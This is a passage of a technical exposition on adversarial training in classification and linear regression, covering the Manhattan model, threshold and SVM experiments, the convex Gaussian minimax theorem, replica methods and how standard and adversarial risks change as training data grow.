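Suppose one coordinate has a class mean of 1 and four others have a class mean of 0.5, all with σ = 2, W = 1 and ε = 0.9. Summing the exact formula over the five coordinates gives a standard risk that falls to −1.08 at n = 7, rises to −0.74 near n = 110, and then falls slowly to −1.00. At first the model learns the signs of all its weights. As the averages in the four weaker coordinates settle near 0.5, below the budget of 0.9, the model discards those coordinates and loses the information they carried. The average in the stronger coordinate settles near 1, only slightly above the budget, so the model needs many more examples before it reliably keeps that coordinate,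 and the final drop in risk comes late.

Even with unlimited data, the robust model uses only the strong coordinate and mislabels 31% of unperturbed test points, while the standard model uses all five coordinates and mislabels 25%.

The turning points in this double descent occur at sample sizes that depend on how each class mean compares with the noise and the budget. If the four weaker coordinates had means above 0.9, the rise in test error would disappear. The interpolation threshold that produces the peak in least squares does not cause this double descent, because the linear loss has no value that counts as a perfect fit.

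### The Manhattan model

Min and colleagues also studied a classification problem that uses the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. Their Manhattan model has locations numbered 1 to N along a horizontal axis. Each location s has two possible points, one at height μ with label 1 and one at height −μ with label −1, where μ is less than 1/4. All 2N points are equally likely. A classifier is a step function f(s) that assigns label 1 to everything above the step and −1 to everything below.

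Many step functions make equally few mistakes, so a vanishingly small penalty on the size of f breaks the ties. This penalty keeps the step at height zero, exactly between the two classes, wherever the training data do not require otherwise. The budget is at most 1/2, so the adversary cannot move a point into the region around another location.

Suppose the training set contains only positive points at some location. The adversary can push them down to height μ − ε, so the trained step must lie at or below that height to classify them correctly under attack. If ε is less than 2μ, the step lies above −μ, and the classifier also labels the unseen negative point correctly. If ε is greater than 2μ, the step falls below −μ, and the classifier mislabels the negative point even without an attack. When the training set contains both classes at a location and ε is greater than 2μ, no step can classify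 both correctly under attack, so training favors the class with more examples.

For ε above 2μ, the classifier therefore gets both points right at every location it has not seen and one of the two wrong at every location it has. The probability that n examples all miss a given location is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, so

standard error = ½ · [1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ].

The standard test error rises with every added training example, from zero to one half, as Theorem 4 of Min and colleagues states. Their proof omits a factor of ½, but this does not affect the conclusion.

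The adversarial error can be worked out in the same way. At an unseen location, the adversary can push either point across height zero, so the classifier fails on both. At a seen location, it withstands every attack on the class it protects and fails on the other. This gives

adversarial error = ½ · [1 + (1 − 1/N)ⁿ],

which falls from 1 to one half. The two errors add up to 1 at every sample size, so each mistake that the extra data prevents under attack costs one on unperturbed inputs.

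| Training examples, n (N = 100 locations) | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 500 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

In the Manhattan model, more data can hurt even without the linear loss, but the conditions are unusual. With no training data, the classifier has zero standard test error because the tie-breaking rule happens to put the step in the ideal place, so data can only make it worse. The budget is also larger than the distance between the two classes, so the adversary can move a positive point exactly where a negative one belongs. Min and colleagues described the model as highly simplified and unlikely to suit real problems.

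### A threshold trained to make the fewest mistakes

An experiment by Min and colleagues is more relevant to moderate budgets. They trained a threshold classifier on one-dimensional data with μ = σ = 1. It predicts 1 for inputs above the threshold w and −1 for inputs below it. Under attack, each positive example moves down by ε and each negative one moves up by ε, and training picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the shifted points. Usually a whole interval of thresholds ties for the fewest mistakes, so they tried both choosing at random within that interval and choosing the threshold in it with the lowest test error.

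For budgets up to 0.5, the standard test error fell with more data after n = 3. It rose for budgets above 1, and rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1.0. This result doesn't depend on the faulty weight formula, so it is better evidence that more data can hurt at budgets below the signal. However, the curve lacks the initial fall of the theorem's full double descent.

Theorem 1's medium regime cannot explain this rise, but a random walk can. As the threshold moves from left to right through the shifted training points, the number of mistakes goes up by one when it passes a positive example and down by one when it passes a negative example. At ε = μ, the two shifted classes have the same distribution, so each step is equally likely to go up or down. The lowest point of such a walk tends to be near its beginning or end, which puts the trained threshold far out in one of the tails.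 As n grows, the outermost examples also lie further out.

With random tie-breaking and ε = μ, the expected standard error is 24% for a single example and approaches about 29% as n grows. The best threshold, w = 0, has an error of 16%. If ε is slightly less than μ, the walk tends slightly to dip around zero. The error first rises much as it does at ε = μ, because this tendency doesn't show in small training sets, then falls towards 16% once the sets are large enough for it to show.

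For budgets below μ in this experiment, the population robust minimiser is w = 0, which is also the best threshold for unperturbed data. The harm arises because the objective is nearly flat, so small samples cannot locate its minimum. The harm disappears with enough data. Above μ, the walk tends to be lowest at its two ends, so the learner approaches a classifier that gives every input the same label, and the error rises to 50% and stays there.

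### Support vector machines and regression

The remaining two experiments measure test loss, which can rise without any increase in classification mistakes. In one, Min and colleagues trained a support vector machine on two Gaussian classes with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and unit variance in both coordinates. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. The hinge loss is zero for margins of at least 1 and grows linearly below that. As data accumulated, the standard hinge loss kept falling for small budgets and kept rising for large ones, with the change between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7. Min and colleagues concluded that in more complicated models, more data may increase the test loss even when the adversary is weaker than the signal.

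The rise at ε = 0.7 need not mean lower accuracy. Because the two coordinates are interchangeable, and so are the two classes, the population robust minimiser gives both coordinates the same positive weight and puts the boundary halfway between the classes for every budget below 1. This is the most accurate boundary possible, with an error rate of 7.9%. The budget affects only the size of the weights. Without the penalty, the ideal weights are about 1.28 each for standard training and 0.64 each for adversarial training at ε = 0.7. The smaller weights raise the hinge loss on unperturbed data from 0.19 to 0.24 but don't change any predictions. Any loss of accuracy at this budget must therefore disappear as the training set grows.

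In regression, by contrast, the size of the weight directly affects the predictions. Min and colleagues fitted y = θ₀x + noise with a single input and Gaussian noise of variance 1, and measured the squared distance between the trained slope and θ₀. With standard normal inputs, more data reduced this distance at ε = 0.6 and increased it at ε = 0.8. With inputs equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, the switch from reducing the distance to increasing it came between ε = 4 and ε = 7.

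The larger scale of the Poisson inputs is a simpler explanation for their greater robustness than the spacing between them. Their root-mean-square size is 6.4, compared with 1 for the Gaussian inputs. Relative to these sizes, the change occurs between 0.6 and 1.1 for the Poisson inputs and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Gaussian inputs, so the ranges overlap. Min and colleagues suggested the spacing explanation because Poisson inputs are whole numbers, at least 1 apart when they differ, whereas Gaussian inputs become more crowded as data accumulate.

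The population robust minimiser points the same way. With squared loss, adversarial training on unlimited data returns a slope of exactly zero once

ε ≥ θ₀ · E[x²] / E|y|,

for a positive θ₀. With θ₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.89 for the Gaussian inputs and 6.8 for the Poisson inputs. Smaller budgets also pull the slope away from its true value. For Gaussian inputs with θ₀ = 1, the slope converges to about 0.40 at ε = 0.6 and to about 0.12 at ε = 0.8. Additional data makes the fitted slope more stable, but the value on which it settles can be further from the truth than a noisier estimate from fewer examples.

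## How can the error of an adversarially trained model be computed exactly?

The classifiers in the last two sections have short formulas because the linear loss splits training into separate problems, one per coordinate. With squared loss, every coordinate of the trained vector θ̂ depends on every training example, and θ̂ has no closed formula. But both risks depend on θ̂ only through its length and its distance from the true vector θ₀, and in the proportional limit these two numbers converge to fixed values. Javanmard and colleagues computed these values for linear regression with an ℓ2 adversary.

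The data model is that of the first section, with standard normal inputs, noise variance pσ² and ‖θ₀‖² = pV².

### Moving the data matrix into one term

Once the inner maximum is solved, training minimises the average of (|yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)². Let z = (θ − θ₀)/√p be the scaled estimation error and b = ‖θ‖/√p the scaled length of the parameter vector. Let X be the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let ω be the noise vector divided by √p, so that its entries have variance σ². The training errors divided by √p are then the entries of ω − Xz, and up to a constant factor training minimises

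(1/2p) Σᵢ (|ωᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, z⟩| + εb)².

The random matrix X sits inside n absolute values, which makes this expression hard to analyse. Javanmard and colleagues therefore treat the training errors as a separate unknown v and use a vector of multipliers u to enforce v = ω − Xz:

min over z and v, max over u, of (1/√p)⟨u, Xz − ω + v⟩ + (1/2p) Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + εb)².

If v breaks the constraint, some u makes the objective as large as one likes, so the minimiser has to respect it. The solution is the same as before, but X now appears only in ⟨u, Xz⟩, which is linear in u and linear in z. (In several places, the paper prints the expanded loss without a factor of n in its ε² term. The final formulas include it.)

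### The convex Gaussian minimax theorem

The convex Gaussian minimax theorem (CGMT) compares two random optimisation problems. The primary problem is

Φ = min over z, max over u, of ⟨u, Xz⟩ + ψ(z, u),

where X has independent standard normal entries and ψ does not depend on X. The auxiliary problem replaces the matrix with two independent standard normal vectors, g with n entries and h with p entries:

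φ = min over z, max over u, of ‖z‖⟨g, u⟩ + ‖u‖⟨h, z⟩ + ψ(z, u).

With 2000 examples in 1000 dimensions, this replaces two million random numbers with 3000. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, proved two inequalities between the optimal values:

- If z and u range over closed and bounded sets and ψ is continuous, then P(Φ < c) ≤ 2P(φ ≤ c) for every number c.
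- If those sets are also convex, and ψ is convex in z and concave in u, then P(|Φ − c| > t) ≤ 2P(|φ − c| ≥ t) for every c and every t > 0.

The first inequality rests on a result that Gordon proved in the 1980s. If we add an independent standard normal number times ‖z‖‖u‖ to the primary objective, the two objectives have the same mean and the same variance, 2‖z‖²‖u‖², at any fixed z and u. They differ only in how their values at different points are correlated, and Gordon's inequality uses this difference to order the two min-max values. The factor of 2 arises because the added term is negative half the time, and then it can only lower the primary value. Convexity lets us swap the minimum and the maximum, and applying the same argument to the negated objective gives the bound on the other side.

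For example, when n exceeds p, the smallest singular value of X is the minimum over unit vectors z of the maximum over unit vectors u of ⟨u, Xz⟩. The auxiliary value is ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √n − √p, so the first inequality shows that the smallest singular value is unlikely to fall much below √n − √p. The second inequality does not apply because a sphere is not a convex set. The lower bound reaches zero at n = p, where the error of least squares peaks.

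The two inequalities bound optimal values, but the risks depend on the minimiser. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) sets out the usual method for locating the minimiser from these bounds. Suppose the auxiliary minimiser has length close to α, and consider the auxiliary problem restricted to lengths outside a small band around α. If the restricted minimum has a strictly higher limit than the unrestricted one, then the primary objective outside the band is also larger than its overall minimum, so the primary minimiser must lie inside the band. The restricted set is not convex, but the argument requires only a lower bound there, which the first inequality provides.

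Adversarially trained regression satisfies the convexity conditions. The worst-case loss is convex in θ because it is a maximum of convex functions of θ. Minimising over v leaves a function that is convex in z and concave in u. Javanmard and colleagues make the sets bounded by capping the lengths of z and u at values too large to affect the solution.

The function ψ must also be independent of X. In regression, subtracting θ₀ achieves this because only the noise remains. In classification, the labels depend on the inputs, so *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) separates the directions that determine the labels from the rest of the input space, where an independent Gaussian matrix can replace the data.

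### From two random vectors to five numbers

In the auxiliary problem, u matters only through its length β and its direction, and the best direction is easy to find. With α for the length of z, the objective becomes

(β/√p)‖v − r‖ + (β/√p)⟨h, z⟩ + (1/2p) Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + εb)², where r = ω − αg.

The entries of r are independent and normal with variance σ² + α². The error on a new test example, divided by √p, has exactly this distribution. So r corresponds to the errors on new examples, and v to the errors on the training examples.

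The length ‖v − r‖ mixes all n examples together. One separates them with the identity that the length of any vector a is the minimum over τ > 0 of ‖a‖²/(2τ) + τ/2, which is reached at τ = ‖a‖. Each training error then solves a problem of its own:

min over v of (v − r)²/(2κ) + ½(|v| + εb)²,

where κ = τg/β, and τg is the τ that goes with ‖v − r‖/√p. As a function of r, the minimum value is the Moreau envelope of the loss. The solution has the same sign as r and size

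|v| = (|r| − κεb)/(1 + κ) if |r| is above κεb, and v = 0 otherwise.

Ordinary least squares shrinks every error by the same factor, 1/(1 + κ). Adversarial training adds a threshold, so errors that would have been small anyway become exactly zero.

Only the direction of z is left to choose. In high dimension, h is almost perpendicular to θ₀, and the best z lies in the plane they span. The trained vector is therefore sθ₀, a shrunken copy of the truth, plus a random vector of length t√p perpendicular to it. Averages over examples and coordinates converge to deterministic values by the law of large numbers.

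Javanmard and colleagues end with a max-min problem in five scalars. It is convex in the two they minimise over, α and τg, and concave in the other three. The table gives each scalar's meaning and its value for two examples per dimension, σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Scalar | Meaning at the solution | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Distance from θ̂ to θ₀, divided by √p | 0.65 |
| β | Length of the multiplier vector u, whose entries are the worst-case training errors divided by √p, or less for examples fitted exactly | 1.64 |
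| γ | Strength with which the adversary's part of the loss pulls θ towards zero | 1.03 |
| τg | Overall difference between the errors on fresh and training examples, ‖v − r‖/√p | 0.51 |
| τh | Combined strength of the pull from the adversary and the pull from the random vector h | 1.25 |

The solution is unique because averaging the Moreau envelope over a normal variable makes it strictly convex, even when the loss is not. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* contains the general lemma.

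### Reading off the two risks

Javanmard and colleagues solve the five-variable problem numerically. After some algebra, its optimality conditions also reduce to three equations in s, t and κ:

s = δ(F + κ)/(1 + κ),

1 − s = δκε · E[|v| + εb]/b,

t² = δ · E[(r − v)²].

Here F is the probability that v = 0, and the averages are over a single normal r with variance σ² + α². The two quantities that determine the risks are

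‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p = α² = (1 − s)²V² + t² and ‖θ̂‖²/p = b² = s²V² + t².

The standard risk is σ² + α². The adversarial risk follows from α and b through the formula given in the first section.

In the example in the table, the solution is s = 0.59, t² = 0.26 and κ = 0.31. The trained model keeps 59% of the true vector and adds a random part about half as long as the true vector. It fits about 8% of the training examples exactly. Its standard risk is 1.42 and its adversarial risk is 2.31. Both are well below those of least squares on the same data and slightly above those of tuned ridge regression. Its average worst-case loss on its own training data is only 1.36.

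The equations reproduce three results from earlier sections:

- With no adversary and δ above 1, no example has v = 0, so F = 0 and s = 1. This gives κ = 1/(δ − 1) and α² = σ²/(δ − 1), the least squares formula.
- As ε shrinks to zero with δ below 1, κ grows without bound and F tends to 1. The first equation then gives s = δ and the third gives t² = δ(σ² + α²). Together they return the formula of Hastie and colleagues for the shortest exact fit.
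- As δ grows, t goes to zero and s approaches the shrinkage that minimises the adversarial risk, which is 0.52 at this budget.

The theorem does not supply the reduction to scalars. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022), which applies the CGMT to the random-features model, describes this step as problem-specific and usually rather challenging.

### How the budget must scale with dimension

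An exact limit is informative only if, as p grows, the attack stays comparable in size to the model's ordinary errors, which are typically of size √p in this regression model.

An ℓ2 attack with budget ε can shift a prediction by up to ε‖θ‖. Since ‖θ‖ is of order √p, the budget should stay constant as p grows. The inputs have length about √p, so a constant budget is a shrinking fraction of the input's length. At p = 1000, a budget of 0.5 is 1.6% of a typical input's length.

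A budget that shrinks to zero as p grows would have no effect on the limiting risk when δ is above 1, and one that grows would make training return θ̂ = 0. In fact, training returns zero once ε exceeds a fixed threshold. Comparing the slopes of the loss at θ = 0 gives

ε ≥ √(π/2) · √(V²/(σ² + V²) + 1/δ).

With σ = V = 1, the threshold is about 1.25 at δ = 2 and falls to 0.89 with unlimited data.

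Under an ℓ∞ attack, the shift is ε‖θ‖₁. If the signal is spread over all p coordinates, ‖θ‖₁ is of order p, so the budget ε must scale as 1/√p to keep the shift at order √p. A per-coordinate budget of 0.5/√p, which is 0.016 at p = 1000, allows a total change of Euclidean length 0.5, the same as in the ℓ2 example. If only k coordinates carry the signal, ‖θ‖₁ is at most √k‖θ‖, and a larger budget, of order 1/√k, keeps the shift at order √p.

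The same reasoning applies to two Gaussian classes. If the class centres stay a fixed distance apart as p grows and every coordinate contributes equally, the class mean μ in each coordinate shrinks like 1/√p. An ℓ∞ budget ε proportional to 1/√p then keeps the relative strength r = ε/μ constant.

Because of these scalings, an exact curve labelled ε = 0.5 describes a different attack at each dimension if the experiment it is compared with measures its budget per coordinate.

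### The replica method

Another way to derive such formulas is the replica method, which physicists developed to study disordered magnets. It treats the training loss as an energy and gives each parameter vector a probability proportional to exp(−η · loss). As η grows, the probability concentrates on the minimiser of the loss. The quantities of interest follow from the logarithm of the normalising constant Z, averaged over random training sets.

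Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging Zᵏ for a whole number k is much easier. It is the normalising constant for k copies, or replicas, of the model that all share one training set. After averaging over Gaussian inputs, the result depends on the copies only through their overlaps, meaning their inner products with one another and with θ₀. The calculation then uses the identity

E[log Z] = limit as k → 0 of (E[Zᵏ] − 1)/k.

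Two of the steps have no general justification. The method derives the formula for E[Zᵏ] for whole numbers k but applies it to k near zero. It also takes the limit of large p before the limit of small k, although the identity requires the opposite order. A third step, replica symmetry, assumes that every pair of copies has the same overlap. This is reasonable when the loss is strictly convex, because there is only one minimum. The assumption can fail when the loss is non-convex, and the calculation can then give a wrong answer.

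In terms of the numbers above, the overlap of θ̂ with itself is b², and its overlap with the truth is sV², both after division by p. Mathematicians have proved many replica formulas for convex problems by other means.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) computes the exact error of adversarially trained linear classifiers from eight equations in eight unknowns, in the style of a replica calculation. Four of the unknowns describe the trained classifier, and each is paired with another that describes how the data or the adversary affects it. The proof uses approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm designed here to end at the trained classifier. The algorithm's average behaviour follows a simple recursion in a few numbers, and this recursion gives the classifier's error.

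One can check the agreement between the routes equation by equation. In the CGMT analysis of regression, β² equals δ times the average squared slope of the Moreau envelope. Tanner and colleagues have the same equation for one of their partner variables, with their classification loss in place of the squared loss. For least squares with an ℓ1 penalty, Bayati and Montanari had already proved the error formula through message passing, and *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* recovers it from the CGMT. The same group of physicists uses both methods, and its *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) relies on a version of the CGMT for generalised linear models.

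### What "exact" covers

Javanmard and colleagues prove that α² and b² are the limits, in probability, of two quantities computed from a random training set. Their theorem applies for any δ if ε is positive, but only for δ above 1 if ε is zero. The inputs must be Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance, although they remark that their analysis extends to correlated coordinates. The theorem also concerns the global minimiser of a convex loss. The loss of a neural network with several trained layers is not convex in the parameters, so the second inequality of the CGMT does not apply.

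Least squares has a formula for its expected risk at every finite size, so we can use it to check how far the limit can be from the error with a real training set. For n above p + 1, the expected excess risk is σ²p/(n − p − 1), while the limit gives σ²p/(n − p). With p = 1000, the two differ by 0.1% at n = 2000 and by about 11% at n = 1010, so the limit is least reliable near the peak.

The error also varies around its average from one training set to another. For least squares, the standard deviation of the excess risk is about √(2δ/((δ − 1)p)) times its mean. At p = 1000, the standard deviation is 6% of the mean for δ = 2 and 15% for δ = 1.1.

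Some features of the limit appear only at extremely large sample sizes. For Gaussian inputs with n < p, the budget threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues, below which adversarial training still fits the data exactly, shrinks to zero as n grows, but only at the rate 1/√(log n). With σ = V = 1, p = 1000 and n = 500, the threshold is about 0.24, and halving it at the same sampling ratio would take billions of examples. At ε = 0.2, the limiting formulas predict that about one training example in 10,000 is not fitted exactly, whereas a real training set of 500 would usually have none, though the predicted risks barely differ.

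### How closely simulations match

Javanmard and colleagues obtained the close match at p = 1000 mentioned in the first section by training models with gradient descent, with σ = V = 1, at several sampling ratios and a range of training budgets. They measured both standard and adversarial risk, using a test budget of 0.5 for the adversarial risk. In separate plots of the standard risk, they averaged over 100 random draws of the noise and inputs. For least squares at δ = 2, averaging 100 runs would reduce the scatter from 6% to 0.6%, so such agreement is a fairly demanding test away from the peak. However, the comparison is visual, and they report no numerical measure of the discrepancy.

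For classification, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* similarly plots simulated standard and robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks against the theoretical curves. The simulated accuracies follow the rises and falls of the curves as the attack budget changes.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Many limits of this kind depend only on the mean and variance of the inputs, a property known as universality. There is good evidence for it in related problems without an adversary. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* simulates inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1, in 768 dimensions, and the errors averaged over five runs match the Gaussian prediction. The simulations minimise the sum of absolute errors plus an ℓ1 penalty, and terms similar to both appear in adversarial training. The paper also notes that an earlier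 proof of its ridge formula, for smoother losses, covers inputs with independent non-Gaussian entries.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) extends the CGMT to a wider class of input distributions and studies where universality fails. Its formulas again summarise the trained model by two quantities, the model's average value and the scale of its random fluctuations. The result is about minimising a training loss in general, so applying it to adversarial training would require checking that the worst-case loss satisfies its assumptions.

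Universality can fail under attack, even in a simple case with no noise, unlimited training data and ε = 0.9. With Gaussian inputs, adversarial training shrinks θ₀ to 75% of its length. If the input coordinates are instead +1 or −1, and θ₀ has a single non-zero entry, adversarial training returns θ₀ itself, even though the inputs have the same mean and variance.

The difference comes from the factor √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in the adversarial risk, which is the ratio of the mean absolute error to the root-mean-square error for a normal variable. In the second case, any shrinkage of θ₀ produces errors of equal size, so the ratio is 1 and shrinkage adds more to the adversarial risk. If θ₀ is spread evenly over many coordinates, the errors are sums of many small independent terms, so they are nearly normal and the result is close to the Gaussian one. The exact formulas are therefore more reliable when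 many inputs each contribute a little than when a few dominate.

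## What happens in linear regression as data grow?

In linear regression under an ℓ2 attack, the robust-standard gap is close to zero when data are scarce and falls without bound as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions. It turns positive at a few examples per dimension and does not close as more data are added. These results follow from Javanmard and colleagues' equations for Gaussian inputs. The paper shows most of its results as plots, so the numbers below come from solving the equations numerically for its example, σ = V = 1, with an attack budget of 0.5 at test time.

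### The best trade-off with unlimited data

Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to the true vector θ₀ points in the same direction as θ₀. The best trade-offs between the two risks therefore come from multiplying θ₀ by a factor s between 0 and 1.

Javanmard and colleagues traced the Pareto curve, which consists of the pairs of risks where neither can fall without the other rising. They minimised λ times the standard risk plus the adversarial risk for every weight λ ≥ 0. The minimiser is θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ solves

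γ = (ε² + √(2/π)·εA) / (1 + λ + √(2/π)·ε/A), with A = √((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²V²) / V.

The number A is the typical size of a test error divided by the length of the parameter vector. At λ = 0 only the adversarial risk counts, so the solution is the population robust minimiser. The equations then give γ = 0.93, which matches the shrinkage to about 52% in the first section.

Most of the gain in robustness requires only a small increase in standard risk. Shrinking θ₀ to 80% of its length raises the standard risk from 1.00 to 1.04 and lowers the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.85. Shrinking it further, from 60% to 52%, raises the standard risk by 0.07 but lowers the adversarial risk by less than 0.01. Someone who cares about both risks would therefore stop well before the population robust minimiser.

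With unlimited data (δ → ∞), adversarial training can reach every point on this curve. Javanmard and colleagues proved that for each λ, some training budget gives the same two risks. For instance, a training budget of about 0.23 shrinks θ₀ to 80% of its original size. Budgets above 0.5 go past the end of the curve and make both risks worse.

The proof contains a slip in the equation for the matching budget. At λ = 0 the matching budget must equal the test budget, 0.5, because adversarial training at that budget with unlimited data minimises the adversarial risk used at test time, but the published equation gives 0.42. The theorem still holds, since the shrinkage changes continuously from none to complete as the training budget grows.

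### The gap changes sign

The next table shows results for a model trained with ε = 0.5 as the amount of data grows. The gap is the model's standard risk minus that of least squares.

| Examples per dimension, δ | Least squares: standard risk | Adversarial training: standard risk | Gap | Tuned ridge: standard risk | Adversarial training: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 3.11 |
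| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 1.78 | 4.20 |
| 0.6 | 2.90 | 2.47 | −0.43 | 1.74 | 4.45 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.88 | minus infinity | 1.62 | 3.32 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.54 | −1.46 | 1.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | −0.58 | 1.41 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.33 | −0.17 | 1.30 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.30 | −0.04 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.03 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.84 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

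The gap changes sign near δ = 4.5, where the adversarially trained model's standard risk is still above its final value of 1.23. Least squares therefore overtakes that model before its own risk drops below 1.23, which happens only at δ = 5.3.

From δ = 1 onwards, both models improve with more data, but the gap between them keeps widening because least squares improves faster. At first it is recovering from its own error peak. Later it converges to the true parameters, while the adversarially trained model converges to a shrunken copy of them. In the classification problem of Chen and colleagues, a weak adversary leaves no gap in the end because both models reach the same weights. In linear regression, the length of θ̂ affects every prediction, so a positive budget leaves a permanent gap whenever there is noise.

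The negative gap reflects the poor performance of least squares as much as any benefit of adversarial training. Ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower standard risk than adversarial training in every row. At δ = 2 the two are within 0.01 of each other, because a budget of 0.5 happens to give almost the right amount of shrinkage for that sample size.

### How long a small budget helps

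Javanmard and colleagues also expanded the standard risk for small budgets. For δ above 1 it equals

δσ²/(δ − 1) − 2√(2/π) · σ³δ^(3/2) / ((δ − 1)²·√(σ² + V²(δ − 1))) · ε,

up to terms of order ε². The coefficient of ε is negative at every finite δ, so a small enough budget always lowers the standard risk. In the example its size is 3.2 at δ = 2 and only 0.2 at δ = 10, which leaves little to gain once data are plentiful.

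A simple approximation shows where the gain turns into a loss. With many examples and a small budget, adversarial training multiplies the least squares estimate by roughly 1 − η, where η = √(2/π)·εσ/V. This adds a bias of η²V² and removes about 2ησ²/δ of variance. The gap is therefore approximately

(2/π)·ε²σ² − 2√(2/π) · εσ³/(Vδ).

The bias term does not depend on the amount of data, while the saving in variance shrinks like 1/δ. The two cancel at

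δ ≈ 2.5 · σ/(Vε).

For ε = 0.5 this gives 5.0 examples per dimension, not far from the exact 4.5, and for ε = 0.1 it gives 25. With enough data, any positive budget raises the standard risk above that of least squares.

By the same approximation, the budget that minimizes standard risk is about 1.25σ/(Vδ), which is 0.125 at δ = 10 in the example. Javanmard and colleagues reported that the standard risk at δ = 10 starts to increase at a budget of about 0.15.

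### The peak moves to smaller samples

Adversarial training lowers the peak in test error and moves it. Javanmard and colleagues plotted the standard risk against model complexity, p/n, and found that a larger budget shifts the peak towards more parameters per example. At a fixed p, the peak therefore occurs with fewer examples. In the example, least squares peaks at δ = 1 with infinite risk. At ε = 0.2 the peak is near δ = 0.83, with a standard risk of about 4.3. At ε = 0.5 it is near 0.6, at about 2.5, and at ε = 1 it is near 0.3 and barely exceeds 2, the risk of predicting zero.

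The peak moves because the model stops fitting its training data exactly while n is still below p. At ε = 0.5, it fits more than 99% of the training examples exactly at δ = 0.25, about 87% at δ = 0.5, 72% at δ = 0.6 and 27% at δ = 1. An exact fit is still possible for any δ up to 1, but it requires a long θ̂, and the adversary can increase the loss more when θ̂ is longer. Javanmard and colleagues describe this as a shift of the interpolation threshold, though in the exact solution the change is gradual and doesn't occur at a single sampling ratio.

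With p = 1000, adversarial training at ε = 0.5 gets worse with more data up to about 600 examples and then improves, while least squares keeps getting worse until 1000. The rise under adversarial training is a weaker form of the usual least-squares peak. The adversarially trained model's adversarial risk also peaks near 600 examples, at 4.45, which is more than twice that of a model that always predicts zero.

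Ribeiro and colleagues studied the same transition in finite samples. In their simulations with 60 examples, the threshold budget for an exact fit rose with the number of features. With 200 features, ridge regression's training error approached zero gradually as the penalty weakened, while adversarial training's error dropped abruptly to zero at the threshold.

A single example shows why the drop is abrupt. Take an input of length 1 with response 1, and let a be the model's prediction. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε, the worst-case error is |1 − a| + ε|a|. The prediction that minimizes it jumps from a = 1, an exact fit, to a = 0 as ε passes 1. With a ridge penalty λa² instead, the best prediction is a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ.

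### Training with a larger budget than the test attack

Javanmard and colleagues fix the sampling ratio δ and a test budget of 0.5, then vary the training budget. This traces what they call the algorithmic trade-off curve, which approaches the Pareto curve as δ grows.

With little data, increasing the training budget lowers both the standard and adversarial risks over much of the algorithmic curve. At δ = 2, raising the budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers the standard risk from 2.00 to 1.42 and the adversarial risk from 4.10 to 2.31. Both risks fall because shrinkage reduces the error from fitting noise and also shortens θ̂. A trade-off appears only at larger training budgets: at ε = 1, the standard risk is back up to 1.70, while the adversarial risk has fallen further, to 1.97.

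The training budget that matches the test attack is therefore not the best one here, even for adversarial risk. With fewer than about four examples per dimension, it performs worse under attack than predicting zero, and with fewer than about two, it also performs worse than tuned ridge regression. The matching budget is optimal with unlimited data, but with limited data the model needs extra shrinkage to offset its estimation error. Ribeiro and colleagues also found in experiments that the best training budget does not always match the test budget.

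### The budget at which the model gives up

As the last section noted, a large enough budget makes adversarial training return θ̂ = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, for any dataset, this happens exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁,

where X is the matrix of inputs, y is the vector of responses, and the norm in the numerator is that of the attack. To see why, consider a small step from zero to θ. Fitting the data better lowers half the sum of squared worst-case errors by about ⟨Xᵀy, θ⟩, and the attack raises it by about ε‖θ‖\*‖y‖₁. By the definition of the dual norm, some θ makes the gain exceed the cost if and only if ε is below this ratio.

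For Gaussian data, this condition gives the threshold from the last section. With unlimited data, that collapse budget is √(π/2) · V/√(σ² + V²), or 0.89 in the example. More noise lowers it, and it would be 0.56 if the noise had twice the standard deviation of the signal.

The collapse budget is higher when data are limited, because Xᵀy also contains noise that the model can fit. A model trained at a budget above 0.89 can therefore start out useful and become useless as data accumulate. The next table shows this for ε = 1 in both training and testing.

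| Examples per dimension, δ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.06 |
| 7.3 or more | 2.00 | 2.00 |

This is the regression counterpart of the strong-adversary regime in classification. The adversarial risk keeps falling as data grow, while the standard risk rises to that of a constant prediction.

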